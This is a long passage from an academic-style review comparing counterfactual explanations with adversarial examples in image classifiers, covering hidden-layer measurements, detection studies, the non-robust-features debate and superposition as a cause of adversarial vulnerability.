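An edit is plausible if it looks like a realistic member of the new class, and faithful if it shows what the classifier responds to. An edit can have one property without the other, and the main objection to a borrowed distance is that it may make edits more plausible but less faithful.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by a fine texture in the fur that people do not notice. PCG moves a real image of a dog towards the original image of a cat, so the final picture will have a dog's ears and muzzle, and the generator may have rendered the texture too. A viewer will conclude that the classifier uses ears and muzzles. The robust network barely responds to the texture, so the energy does not push PCG to remove it or make it visible.

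Zaher and colleagues ran the gradient search without a distance term on an ordinary animal classifier and on a robust one. The perceptual distance between original and edit was 0.71 with the ordinary classifier and 0.32 with the robust one, whose edits also looked much more like real animals. The plain search thus revealed a difference between the two classifiers. PCG produced smooth, convincing edits even for an ordinary classifier, with a distance of 0.19. Zaher and colleagues consider it a strength that PCG's behaviour hardly depends on whether the classifier is robust, but this also means that a convincing PCG edit is no evidence that the classifier uses realistic features.

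Other methods put plausibility first by design. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, add a penalty that holds spurious features fixed during the search. They acknowledge that the classifier may rely on such features, but regard changes to them as neither meaningful nor useful to act on. If their method worked as intended on the faces with watermarks, it would reshape the mouth and leave the watermark alone, so an engineer would not learn about the shortcut. LeapFactual's reliable counterfactuals have a milder version of this problem. They continue past the point where the label changes, so they include changes that were not needed to change it. This makes them better training images but less exact descriptions of the classifier's decision.

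Bender and colleagues took the other side in their 2025 paper, preferring an ugly edit that correctly reveals what a classifier uses to a beautiful one that does not. They tested this on the Square data, where they knew that the classifier relied on the background and not on the square. They compared how often the edits changed the background with how often the background really dominated, so a score near 100% is ideal. SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. DiME changed the label in almost a third of its attempts but never exposed the background. Restricting a search to realistic images can therefore hide the feature that matters, although SCE's result shows that it need not.

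Defenders of realistic edits can reply that these methods have uncovered real weaknesses in classifiers. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that in ACE's edits, many faces relabelled "old" were frowning, and faces relabelled "smiling" had high, red cheekbones. They tested these patterns with new photographs. A frown was enough to change one person's label from "young" to "old", and the classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones "smiling" when they were not. Red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence further. Bender and colleagues used SCE to find that a classifier for blond hair also responds to features associated with gender.

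These discoveries are convincing because the researchers checked them on the classifier or knew independently what to expect. But they all concern features that people can see, and the objection is strongest for features that people cannot see. Zaher and colleagues did not plant a known shortcut in their classifiers, so we don't know how PCG would do on such a test. They also caution that the robust network is reliable only near the kind of images it was trained on, and that the generator has to represent the same kind of image well. Both conditions may fail for medical scans, where a misleading explanation could do the most harm.

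One of their measurements does concern the explained classifier itself. They divided the rise in the target score by the length of the displacement in the classifier's last hidden layer. The ratio was 0.43 for PCG and between 0.09 and 0.25 for the other methods, so PCG raised the score more per unit of movement in that layer. But the ratio uses only the displacement's length, and researchers also need its direction to find out whether the classifier responded to the muzzle or to the fur.

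## Do hidden layers respond differently to the two kinds of change?

How far a hidden layer's representation moves when the input changes shows how strongly the layer responded. The direction shows whether the representation moved towards those of the new class or to a place that real members of the class rarely reach. An adversarial perturbation and a counterfactual edit that lead to the same label can still move the representation by different distances or in different directions, and may do so in some layers but not in others.

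### Measuring the response of a layer

The simplest measure divides the length of the displacement by the length of the original activation vector: ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖. Dividing makes it easier to compare layers, because typical activations are larger in some layers than in others. To measure direction, researchers can subtract the old class's average activation vector from the new class's and calculate the cosine of the angle between this difference and the displacement. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

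Suppose that a hidden layer has two neurons and that a photograph of a cat gives the activations (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Cats average (2, 4) at this layer and dogs average (6, 7), so the difference between the class averages is (4, 3). The final layer computes a score, the first activation minus half the second, and labels the input "dog" if the score is more than 2. This photograph scores 1. A visible edit that turns the cat into a dog moves the activations to (7, 7), while a faint perturbation moves them to (6, 0). The displacements are (4, 3) and (3, −4). Both have length 5, the same as the original vector, so both have a relative size of 1. Both also change the label, with scores of 3.5 and 6. But the cosine with the class difference is 1 for the edit and 0 for the perturbation, so the perturbed image is labeled "dog" even though its activations have not moved at all in the direction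 that separates the average dog from the average cat.

Other measures depend only on where the hidden representation ends up. The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a class average in units of the class's own spread, adjusted for neurons that vary together. For an activation vector h it is √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the class's activations. If the dogs' two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the edited picture is 0.5 from the dog average and the perturbed one is 7, farther than almost any real dog would be.

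A nearest-neighbour count assumes less about the shape of a class. It finds the training images whose activations at a layer are most similar to those of the test image, and counts how many belong to each class. Researchers can also train an autoencoder on one layer's activations for ordinary images. It reconstructs similar activations well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. A low error does not identify the class, because the autoencoder should reconstruct activations for cats and dogs equally well.

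### A perturbation that imitates another image

Most attacks aim only to change the label, but Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted a hidden layer. They took a source photograph, such as one of a car, and a guide photograph g, such as one of a dog. They then searched for an altered version of the source, x′, that minimised ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖², where φ gives the layer's activations for an image. They limited the change to each colour value, usually to 10 steps out of 255, so the result still looked like the car.

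Most of their tests used FC7, the 4,096-neuron last hidden layer of CaffeNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs. On average, the search reduced the distance to the guide's activations to 12% of its starting value. At that ratio, the change in activations is at most 7 degrees off the straight line from source to guide. CaffeNet gave 95 of 100 altered images the guide's class, although the search had not used the labels. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. The altered images' activations also passed two tests of whether they were typical of the real images around the guide.

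Someone who saw only the measurements at FC7 would therefore mistake the altered image of a car for an ordinary photograph of a dog. A typical hidden representation does not prove that a change was meaningful, at least when the search targeted that layer. Earlier layers were harder to imitate. When the search targeted the second convolutional layer, 66% of the distance remained.

Ordinary attacks affect the hidden layers differently. Sabour and colleagues compared their images with ones made by Szegedy's search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For each layer, they took the neurons that were active for the source image, the altered image or both, and calculated what share were active for both.

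| Layer of CaffeNet | Attack on the label | Attack on the hidden representation |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| FC7 | 39% | 12% |

Both attacks have larger effects in deeper layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) suggests this is because each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. These increases multiply, so five layers that each double the distance make it 32 times as long. But the attack on the label kept more of the source image's active neurons at every layer than the imitation attack did. Its images also did not fit in among their nearest neighbours at FC7, whereas the imitations did.

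Ordinary attacks move an image towards its new class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the last convolutional layer's responses to adversarial and real images. Many adversarial images were unusually far from real images of their original class, and the great majority had moved closer to their new class. An adversarial image can thus move closer to its new class and still be unusual for it.

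Sabour and colleagues also repeated their attack on untrained versions of CaffeNet. With one kind of random weights, the remaining distance at FC7 was again 12%, and with another it was 26%. An attacker's ability to steer a hidden layer may therefore come largely from the network's architecture, and it is poor evidence about what the network has learned. When the researchers replaced CaffeNet with its linear approximation around the source image, at least 80% of the distance remained, so the arithmetic of linear scores doesn't readily explain this ability either. The attack worked less well on handwritten digits and other low-resolution images, where it often succeeded only with changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible.

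### Where the paths separate

The activations across a network's layers might reveal an attack on the label, even if those in the final layer look fairly normal. Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Features Distance Spaces*, tested this on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. They recorded the activations after each of its 16 main blocks and compared them with 1,000 reference points, one for each class. In the best version, each reference point was the training image most central to its class. A second network processed the 16 resulting lists in order and estimated whether the image was adversarial.

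They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector reached 0.988 overall. It scored at least 0.996 on FGSM, PGD and two related attacks, but only 0.854 on Szegedy's search, whose perturbations were usually smaller.

These figures show that the paths differ, but not how. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), a later paper on detection, classes the method as supervised because the detector learns from labelled adversarial images. The detector can therefore use any regularity that separates those images from ordinary ones. Carrara and colleagues did not include images with random noise, so it may partly have learned to recognise any added pattern. They also assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector. The imitation attack suggests that an attacker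 who did know could make at least some layers look normal.

To control for noise, Wójcik and colleagues counted images with random noise as normal. They trained autoencoders on several layers of two networks, using three sets of small photographs. For each layer they recorded the reconstruction error, which indicates how far an activation vector lies from the manifold of normal activations, and the length of the autoencoder's code, which roughly indicates the vector's position along that manifold. A detector trained without adversarial images reached AUCs between 0.78 and 0.99 for FGSM, but between 0.62 and 0.90 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A detector trained with adversarial images reached 0.95 to 0.98 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

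Images made with FGSM already produced unusual activations in early layers. Images made with DeepFool or with Carlini and Wagner's attack produced activations that stayed among the normal ones for several layers and separated from them near the end. Stronger attacks, which need smaller perturbations, therefore produce activations that stay normal through more layers.

Wójcik and colleagues conclude that adversarial images move mainly away from the manifold of normal activations and less along it, because reconstruction error was usually a better indicator than code length. But code length is a poor measure of movement along the manifold. A typical cat and a typical dog can have codes of equal length, so a move from one to the other might not change the length at all. Also, for PGD on one of the two networks, a ResNet, code length was the better indicator on two of the three datasets.

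### Attacks that stay near the original class

Counting an image's nearest neighbours can show whether it has moved towards its new class, which reconstruction error cannot. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) compared attacks that limit different kinds of distance from the original image. They used a fully connected network and a convolutional network for MNIST, and a larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10. At each hidden layer, they found the adversarial example's nearest neighbours among training images from the original class and the wrongly predicted class, and counted how many came from each.

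PGD, which limits L∞ distance, had the strongest effect. In the fully connected network and the CIFAR-10 network, almost all neighbours of its adversarial examples came from the wrong class after several layers. In the convolutional MNIST network, this happened only at the end. Adversarial examples from the L1 and L2 attacks often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer.

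Distances in layers of different sizes are hard to compare, so the researchers also developed a measure that uses pixel distances at every layer (Bečková, *Adversarial Attacks and Their Effect on Neural Networks in Classification Tasks*, doctoral thesis, 2024). At a given layer, a program finds the weighted mixture of nearby training activations that best matches the adversarial example's activation. It then blends the corresponding training images with the same weights and measures how far the blended image is from the original class and from the predicted class. In the fully connected network, the blend moved gradually from the original class to the predicted one. In the convolutional networks, most of the shift happened in the last few layers.

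Some adversarial examples were still closer to their original class at the last hidden layer, even though the network misclassified them. Bečková does not explain this. One possible reason is that the decision boundary need not lie halfway between the classes, as the two-neuron example shows. There, the final layer depends on a particular combination of activations, and an attack can change that combination while leaving most of the representation unchanged.

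The attacks also differed in the size of their perturbations and in when they stopped. On CIFAR-10, PGD's perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.46, seven times the 0.21 of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Length alone cannot explain why PGD affected the class distances more, because an attack that changed as few pixels as possible had a smaller effect than PGD despite an even greater average length, 2.19. The stopping rule probably matters too. PGD keeps raising the loss within its limit, while the few-pixel attack stops as soon as the label changes. An image just past the decision boundary should have a more mixed set of neighbours than one far beyond it, whatever distance measure the attack uses.

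### Edits chosen for their meaning

Three studies from 2026 measured how hidden representations respond to changes in meaning. The researchers chose the changes in advance rather than searching for the closest input with a different label, so their results are only indirect evidence about counterfactual explanations.

In *CI-JEPA*, Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026) worked with photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Their network learns without labels by predicting the hidden representation of a masked part of an image from the visible part. They added a second task, predicting the displacement that an edit causes. One edit covered the centre of the flower, which they expected to matter for recognising it. Two others blurred or tinted the background, which they expected not to matter.

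Covering the flower's centre moved the representation by an average of 4.42, compared with 3.48 for the tint and 2.83 for the blur. Dutta and colleagues had hoped for this order, but the gap is modest. The standard deviation for the tint was 0.98, so many tinted backgrounds moved the representation as far as a covered centre typically did. Dutta and colleagues point out that the edits differed in strength, area and the artifacts they left, and that they did not report these measurements for networks without the extra training. They also measured only the length of the displacement, not its direction. Covering a flower's centre removes information without turning the flower into another species, so it is unclear which class average the representation should have approached.

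Studies of language models can change meaning more precisely, because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models in pairs using representational similarity analysis. This method lists the distances between every two sentences in a hidden layer of each model, then calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. In their counterfactual version, the second list contains the distances from original sentences to altered ones. If an alteration moves the representations only slightly compared with the distances between sentences, the correlation should hardly fall.

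Changing negation, for example from "nobody is riding the bicycle" to "a person is riding the bicycle", reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping the roles in "the president advised the doctor" made almost no difference, although it reverses who advised whom. In a separate test, paraphrases that kept the meaning reduced the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words reduced it to 0.22. Scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did in the first layer, but paraphrases matched better in deeper layers.

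These results suggest that deeper layers depend less on which words are present and more on how the words combine, but that some changes in meaning barely affect these layers. Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, which may have hidden part of the effect of exchanging roles. Their method compares the geometry of two models, so it doesn't measure how far, or in what direction, a change to a sentence moves the activations within a single model.

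In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured how activations at different positions in multiple-choice prompts vary together, and found a less orderly pattern. Rewrites that preserved the meaning strongly changed these relationships in late layers, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning did. Eliasof notes that the meaning-changing edits mixed changes of content with changes of wording.

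A stricter test used 30 sets of prompts for one model and 20 for another, with equal numbers of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). One edit reversed a relation, such as "Alice is left of Bob", by replacing "left" with "right". The control edit renamed Alice and Bob. Reversing the relation changed the late layers' geometry more in both models. However, the measure depends on the correct answer, which changes only when the relation is reversed, so part of the difference comes from the measure itself. A large response to an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed the meaning, unless the comparison controls for wording. The equivalent control for images is a change in pixels that leaves the class unchanged.

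### Comparing both on the same images

None of these studies applied both an attack and a counterfactual search to the same images, with the same target class and network. Zaher and colleagues came close, because many of the results they compared with PCG's were adversarial, but they used only the length of the displacement.

Comparing results from separate studies would be misleading. A counterfactual edit that reshapes a mouth usually changes the pixels far more than an attack does, so a larger shift in a hidden layer's activations is unsurprising. Dividing by the size of the input change does not fully correct for this, because the layer's response need not grow in proportion. Without a random-noise control, we also can't tell how much of the response any change of the same size would produce.

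The target class also affects the comparison. Carrara and colleagues mostly used attacks that accept any wrong label, whereas a counterfactual search usually targets a particular class. An image of a cat probably has to change less to be classified as a dog than as a truck. Pócoš and colleagues controlled for this by fixing the pair of classes when they compared attacks.

Image generators add another difference because they can reproduce a photograph imperfectly, as StyleGAN3 did with some faces. If researchers measure how a hidden layer's activations change from those for the original photograph, the change includes the effect of these errors, which a direct attack on the pixels does not introduce.

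A matched experiment would use one network and one target class for each image, and would compare five versions of that image:

| Version of the image | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The generator's reproduction, without an edit | A common starting point, so that the generator's errors do not count as a response |
| An attack towards the target class | The adversarial displacement |
| A counterfactual edit towards the same class, which people agree now shows that class | The counterfactual displacement |
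| Random noise of the same L2 length as the attack | The response to any faint change of that size |
| A visible edit of the same L2 length as the counterfactual, with the class unchanged | The response to any visible change of that size |

Both searches should stop at the same predicted probability for the target class, such as 90%, so that neither result lies much farther past the boundary than the other. The researchers could also run the attack with several size limits, up to the size of the counterfactual edit. They would then take all the measurements at every layer, using class averages and neighbours from images not used in either search.

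The two kinds of change must agree to some extent in the last hidden layer. If the final scores are linear in that layer's activations, with weights w₁ for the old class and w₂ for the new one, every displacement v that changes the label must make (w₂ − w₁) · v larger than the old class's lead. The earlier layers are therefore more informative. If the counterfactual edit moves the activations towards the new class in the middle layers and the attack does so only near the end, the network reaches the same label through different intermediate representations. If the directions agree in every layer, the two changes differ in something outside the network, either the true label or what people can see.

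Class averages can mislead. For Delzer and Bender's watermarked faces, the difference between the averages would combine smiles with bold watermarks, so making a watermark bolder could seem to move a face in the right direction. Calculating the averages from images in which smiling and watermark boldness are unrelated would avoid this.

Even a shift in the right direction may not be the cause of the label change. To test this, researchers can copy some of the changed input's activations into the network's run on the original input and recompute the later layers. Eliasof did this with language models, copying the hidden states of a replacement answer into the original prompt. At the layer where the model's representation was most compressed, this made the replacement the model's top choice in about one in ten examples.

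With images, researchers could copy only the part of each displacement that lies along the difference between the class averages. In the two-neuron example, this would change the label to "dog" for the visible edit but leave it as "cat" for the faint perturbation, whose effect on the label comes entirely from the rest of its displacement.

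## Why small perturbations work: useful patterns or overlapping features

A tiny change to the pixels can move a hidden representation far enough to change the label, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the perturbation adds a faint pattern that is more common in images of the new class. In that case, it shows something the network has learned about the world. The other is that the network stores its features in overlapping directions, and the perturbation works through the overlaps. The label change would then be a side effect of how the network stores what it has learned.

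### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the first explanation its best-known form in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and f averages zero over the data. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is one that is useful but not robust.

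A pattern can be both informative and fragile, as an invented example shows. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose that images of one class contain a faint pattern that moves each value up or down by 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, and images of the other class contain its reverse. If the values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, no single value is much help in telling the classes apart. But a network can multiply each value by the pattern's sign at that position and add up the results. The sum averages 15.4 for one class and −15.4 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so its sign gives the right class about 99.7% of the time. An attacker can turn one pattern into the other by changing each value by 0.01, which is less than three steps in an 8-bit file.

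Ordinary training rewards whatever improves accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real image datasets contain patterns of this kind. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, used it to perturb each training image towards another class, and relabelled the image as that class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

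When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% with wrong labels and 96.6% with normal training.

In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. A network could then fit the training set by learning, for example, to label anything that looks like a dog "cat", but a network that did this would get almost every ordinary image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

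If this explanation is right, an adversarial perturbation gives a true counterfactual about patterns that people do not see. The altered image still shows a panda, but the added pattern would be real statistical evidence for "gibbon". Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as networks rely on such patterns, we cannot expect explanations to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

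In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images. The new network reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. When they used adversarial training to discourage reliance on non-robust features, accuracy on ordinary tissue images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, but accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. Non-robust features therefore seem to help as long as new images closely resemble the training images.

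### How much the wrong labels prove

The perturbations may also contain weak traces of features that people do recognise. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version, which leaves most of the result unexplained. They also explain the version with fixed wrong labels poorly, because the visible features there are much stronger and point to the wrong class.

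*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) qualifies the claim that people cannot see the patterns. Averaging the perturbations that different networks produce for the same image removes much of the noise and can reveal recognisable shapes, such as parts of a frog. Some perturbations hide features of the original class, and others add features of a new one.

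A pattern's usefulness may also depend on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a feature counts as useful only if it also helps networks trained for other kinds of task. It concludes that non-robust features should not be called real features.

Some adversarial examples seem to contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that would fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data. Each step lowered the attacked network's loss for the wrong class and the other networks' loss for the correct class. The attack succeeded on its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

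Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with fixed wrong labels. A new network trained on ordinary PGD images classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly. A network trained on the images that fooled only one network classified 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted wrong label 75.9% of the time. It had learned to label visible dogs as "cats", as expected if it learned nothing from the perturbations.

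Overfitting can also produce adversarial examples. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. An obvious linear rule solves this task and withstands large changes to every pixel. But once the network had also fitted the wrong labels, tiny changes could flip its classification of almost every test image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

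In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the two kinds are. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output. A score of 0 means the average output did not change, and a score of 1 means it changed as much as it would for a real change of class. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value, 64.3% of successful attacks on a CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. With changes of up to 8/255, only 0.2% did. This suggests that the smallest attacks often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones nearly always affect the copies as well.

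The two kinds also differ in stability. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD images kept the attacker's label, but 85.7% of those designed to fool only one network went back to their original label.

### How overlapping features interfere

The second explanation starts from superposition. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, and the hidden vector h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. The network reads feature j by multiplying h by vⱼ:

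vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from the others. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the sum is usually small, and a network can learn to ignore small readings. An attacker can make the sum large by slightly raising many features that overlap the target feature. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5, although its own activation has not changed.

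In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial task. Each input consists of several numbers for each class, and the true class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network must compress the input into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the sums determine the true class of any altered input, Freiesleben's criterion can be computed exactly.

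A small example of overlapping features is a network with four classes, one input number per class, and two hidden dimensions. The network stores and reads the classes along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Classes 1 and 3 share one axis in opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 share the other, so the hidden vector is (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄). This arrangement works well when most inputs are zero, but it can fail when several are nonzero.

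The table shows an input that the network classifies correctly and two ways of changing its answer to class 2.

| Change | Input after the change | Hidden vector | Network's class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.06 · (−1, 1, 1, −1) | (0.54, 0.46, 0.36, 0.24) | (0.18, 0.22) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.11 · (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.49, 0.51, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.19, 0.21) | 2 | 2 |

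The first change is adversarial because the first number is still the largest. The second change makes the second number the largest, so the network's new answer is correct. The adversarial change is smaller, with an L2 length of 0.12 compared with about 0.156. It can be smaller because it raises input 3, which lowers the reading for class 1, and lowers input 4, which raises the reading for class 2. Neither input affects whether the first number is larger than the second.

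Stevinson and colleagues derived the best direction for such an attack in a linear network. To raise class k's score relative to class j's as much as possible for a given L2 length, the perturbation should be a multiple of

Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

Here wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes, and the columns of the matrix Wₑ are the directions in which it stores the inputs. In the example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Taking its dot product with each of the four storage directions gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), the adversarial direction in the table.

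Both changes move the hidden vector in the direction (−1, 1). If the second change were 0.12 · (−1, 1, 0, 0), it would produce the same hidden vector as the attack, (0.18, 0.22), and the true class would still be 2. Every later layer would then receive identical activations, and measuring the displacement's length and direction, or counting nearest neighbours, would give the same results for both changes. Finding out whether the input really changed class would require looking at the input itself, not just the hidden vector.

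A large enough step in the adversarial direction can also change the true class. Adding 0.11 · (−1, 1, 1, −1) changes the input to (0.49, 0.51, 0.41, 0.19), whose true class is 2. When the multiplier is between 0.05 and 0.1, the network's answer has changed but the true class has not. This gap exists because the overlap makes the network's reading change twice as fast as the difference between the first two inputs.

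### Changing the amount of superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether more superposition makes a network easier to attack. They adapted small models from Elhage et al. (2022). Each model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. The models have no classes, so an attack's success is measured by how much it increases the reconstruction error.

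Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often features were active in the training data. Rarely active features seldom interfere with each other, so a model can store more of them. The 30 models they trained ranged from one in which every feature was always active to one in which each feature was active a tenth of the time. Models that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, as in the four-class example, so it does not depend only on the amount of superposition.

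They also ran the experiment in the other direction, and found that adversarial training made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high in the model trained without it. Many of the adversarially trained models were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, perhaps because some arrangements of overlapping features are harder to exploit.

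The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can list all the features that an image classifier has learned. Gorton and Lewis therefore relied on proxies for superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, some of which had been adversarially trained to make them robust. With the same number of active dictionary directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately. The researchers took this to mean less superposition, and could not think of another explanation. But a robust network's activations might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap less.

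Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active at each stage of the network, using 100,000 images per condition. At the last stage, clean images averaged 126 active features and PGD images averaged 351. This fits the idea that an attack weakly activates many interfering features, but FGSM images averaged only 128. They suggest that PGD's repeated steps can exploit interference that has built up over earlier layers. The PGD count may instead be high because the autoencoder needs more features to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on.

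Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its robustness changed. Their experiments on that network show only that adversarial training changes their proxies for superposition. They acknowledge that adversarial examples may also have other causes, and that they cannot tell how much superposition contributes.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective features" from each feature's share of the total activation. Four equally active features count as 4, while one feature with 97% of the activation and three with 1% each count as about 1.2 in total. They measured superposition as this count divided by the number of neurons.

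Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in networks that distinguished only two classes, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deep layers had up to four times as many as before. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, and that a network without it has to drop some.

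These results contradict the simple rule that robustness requires less superposition, but they do not refute the interference mechanism, because the feature count does not depend on the angles between feature directions. A network could use more features and still arrange the ones that matter for its decisions so that they hardly interfere with each other. The two studies also used different data, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes may leave a ResNet18 with little spare capacity.

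### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with the perturbations that PGD found on the artificial task. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions gave about 0.

Much of this agreement follows from the algebra. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows a closely related gradient. Attacks without access to the gradient are a better test. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs had a cosine of 0.79 with the formula, and one that uses no gradient information had a cosine of 0.55.

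The researchers then gave every class its own hidden dimension, which removed the need for compression. They made 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size and found no adversarial example. Every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed which class had the largest sum. In the four-class example, the network would compare the first and second inputs directly, and (−1, 1, 0, 0) would be the best direction for changing its answer.

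Adding enough dimensions in this experiment not only changes superposition but also lets the network represent the true rule exactly, so it can become Freiesleben's perfect classifier. More dimensions would not necessarily bring an image classifier closer to human judgment.

Accuracy under attack fell as compression increased. With two hidden dimensions, it was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This is good evidence that the attacks exploit the overlaps themselves.

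For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they calculated how strongly the perturbation pushed towards each class and compared this with how much that class's direction overlapped with the attack's. They left out the original and predicted classes, because an attack affects those by design. For example, when an attack made the network classify a truck as a car, it also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse".

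The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation between overlaps and attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell as the layer got wider, as the researchers predicted. A ResNet-50 showed a similar fall, from 0.80 to 0.33, while its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%, so the narrowest network's very low accuracy does not explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the representations actually used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

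But a high correlation is partly due to the layer's geometry. When the layer has only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so raising one score must change most of the others in a predictable way. The correlation is therefore better evidence of how an attack affects the other scores than of why the attack works.

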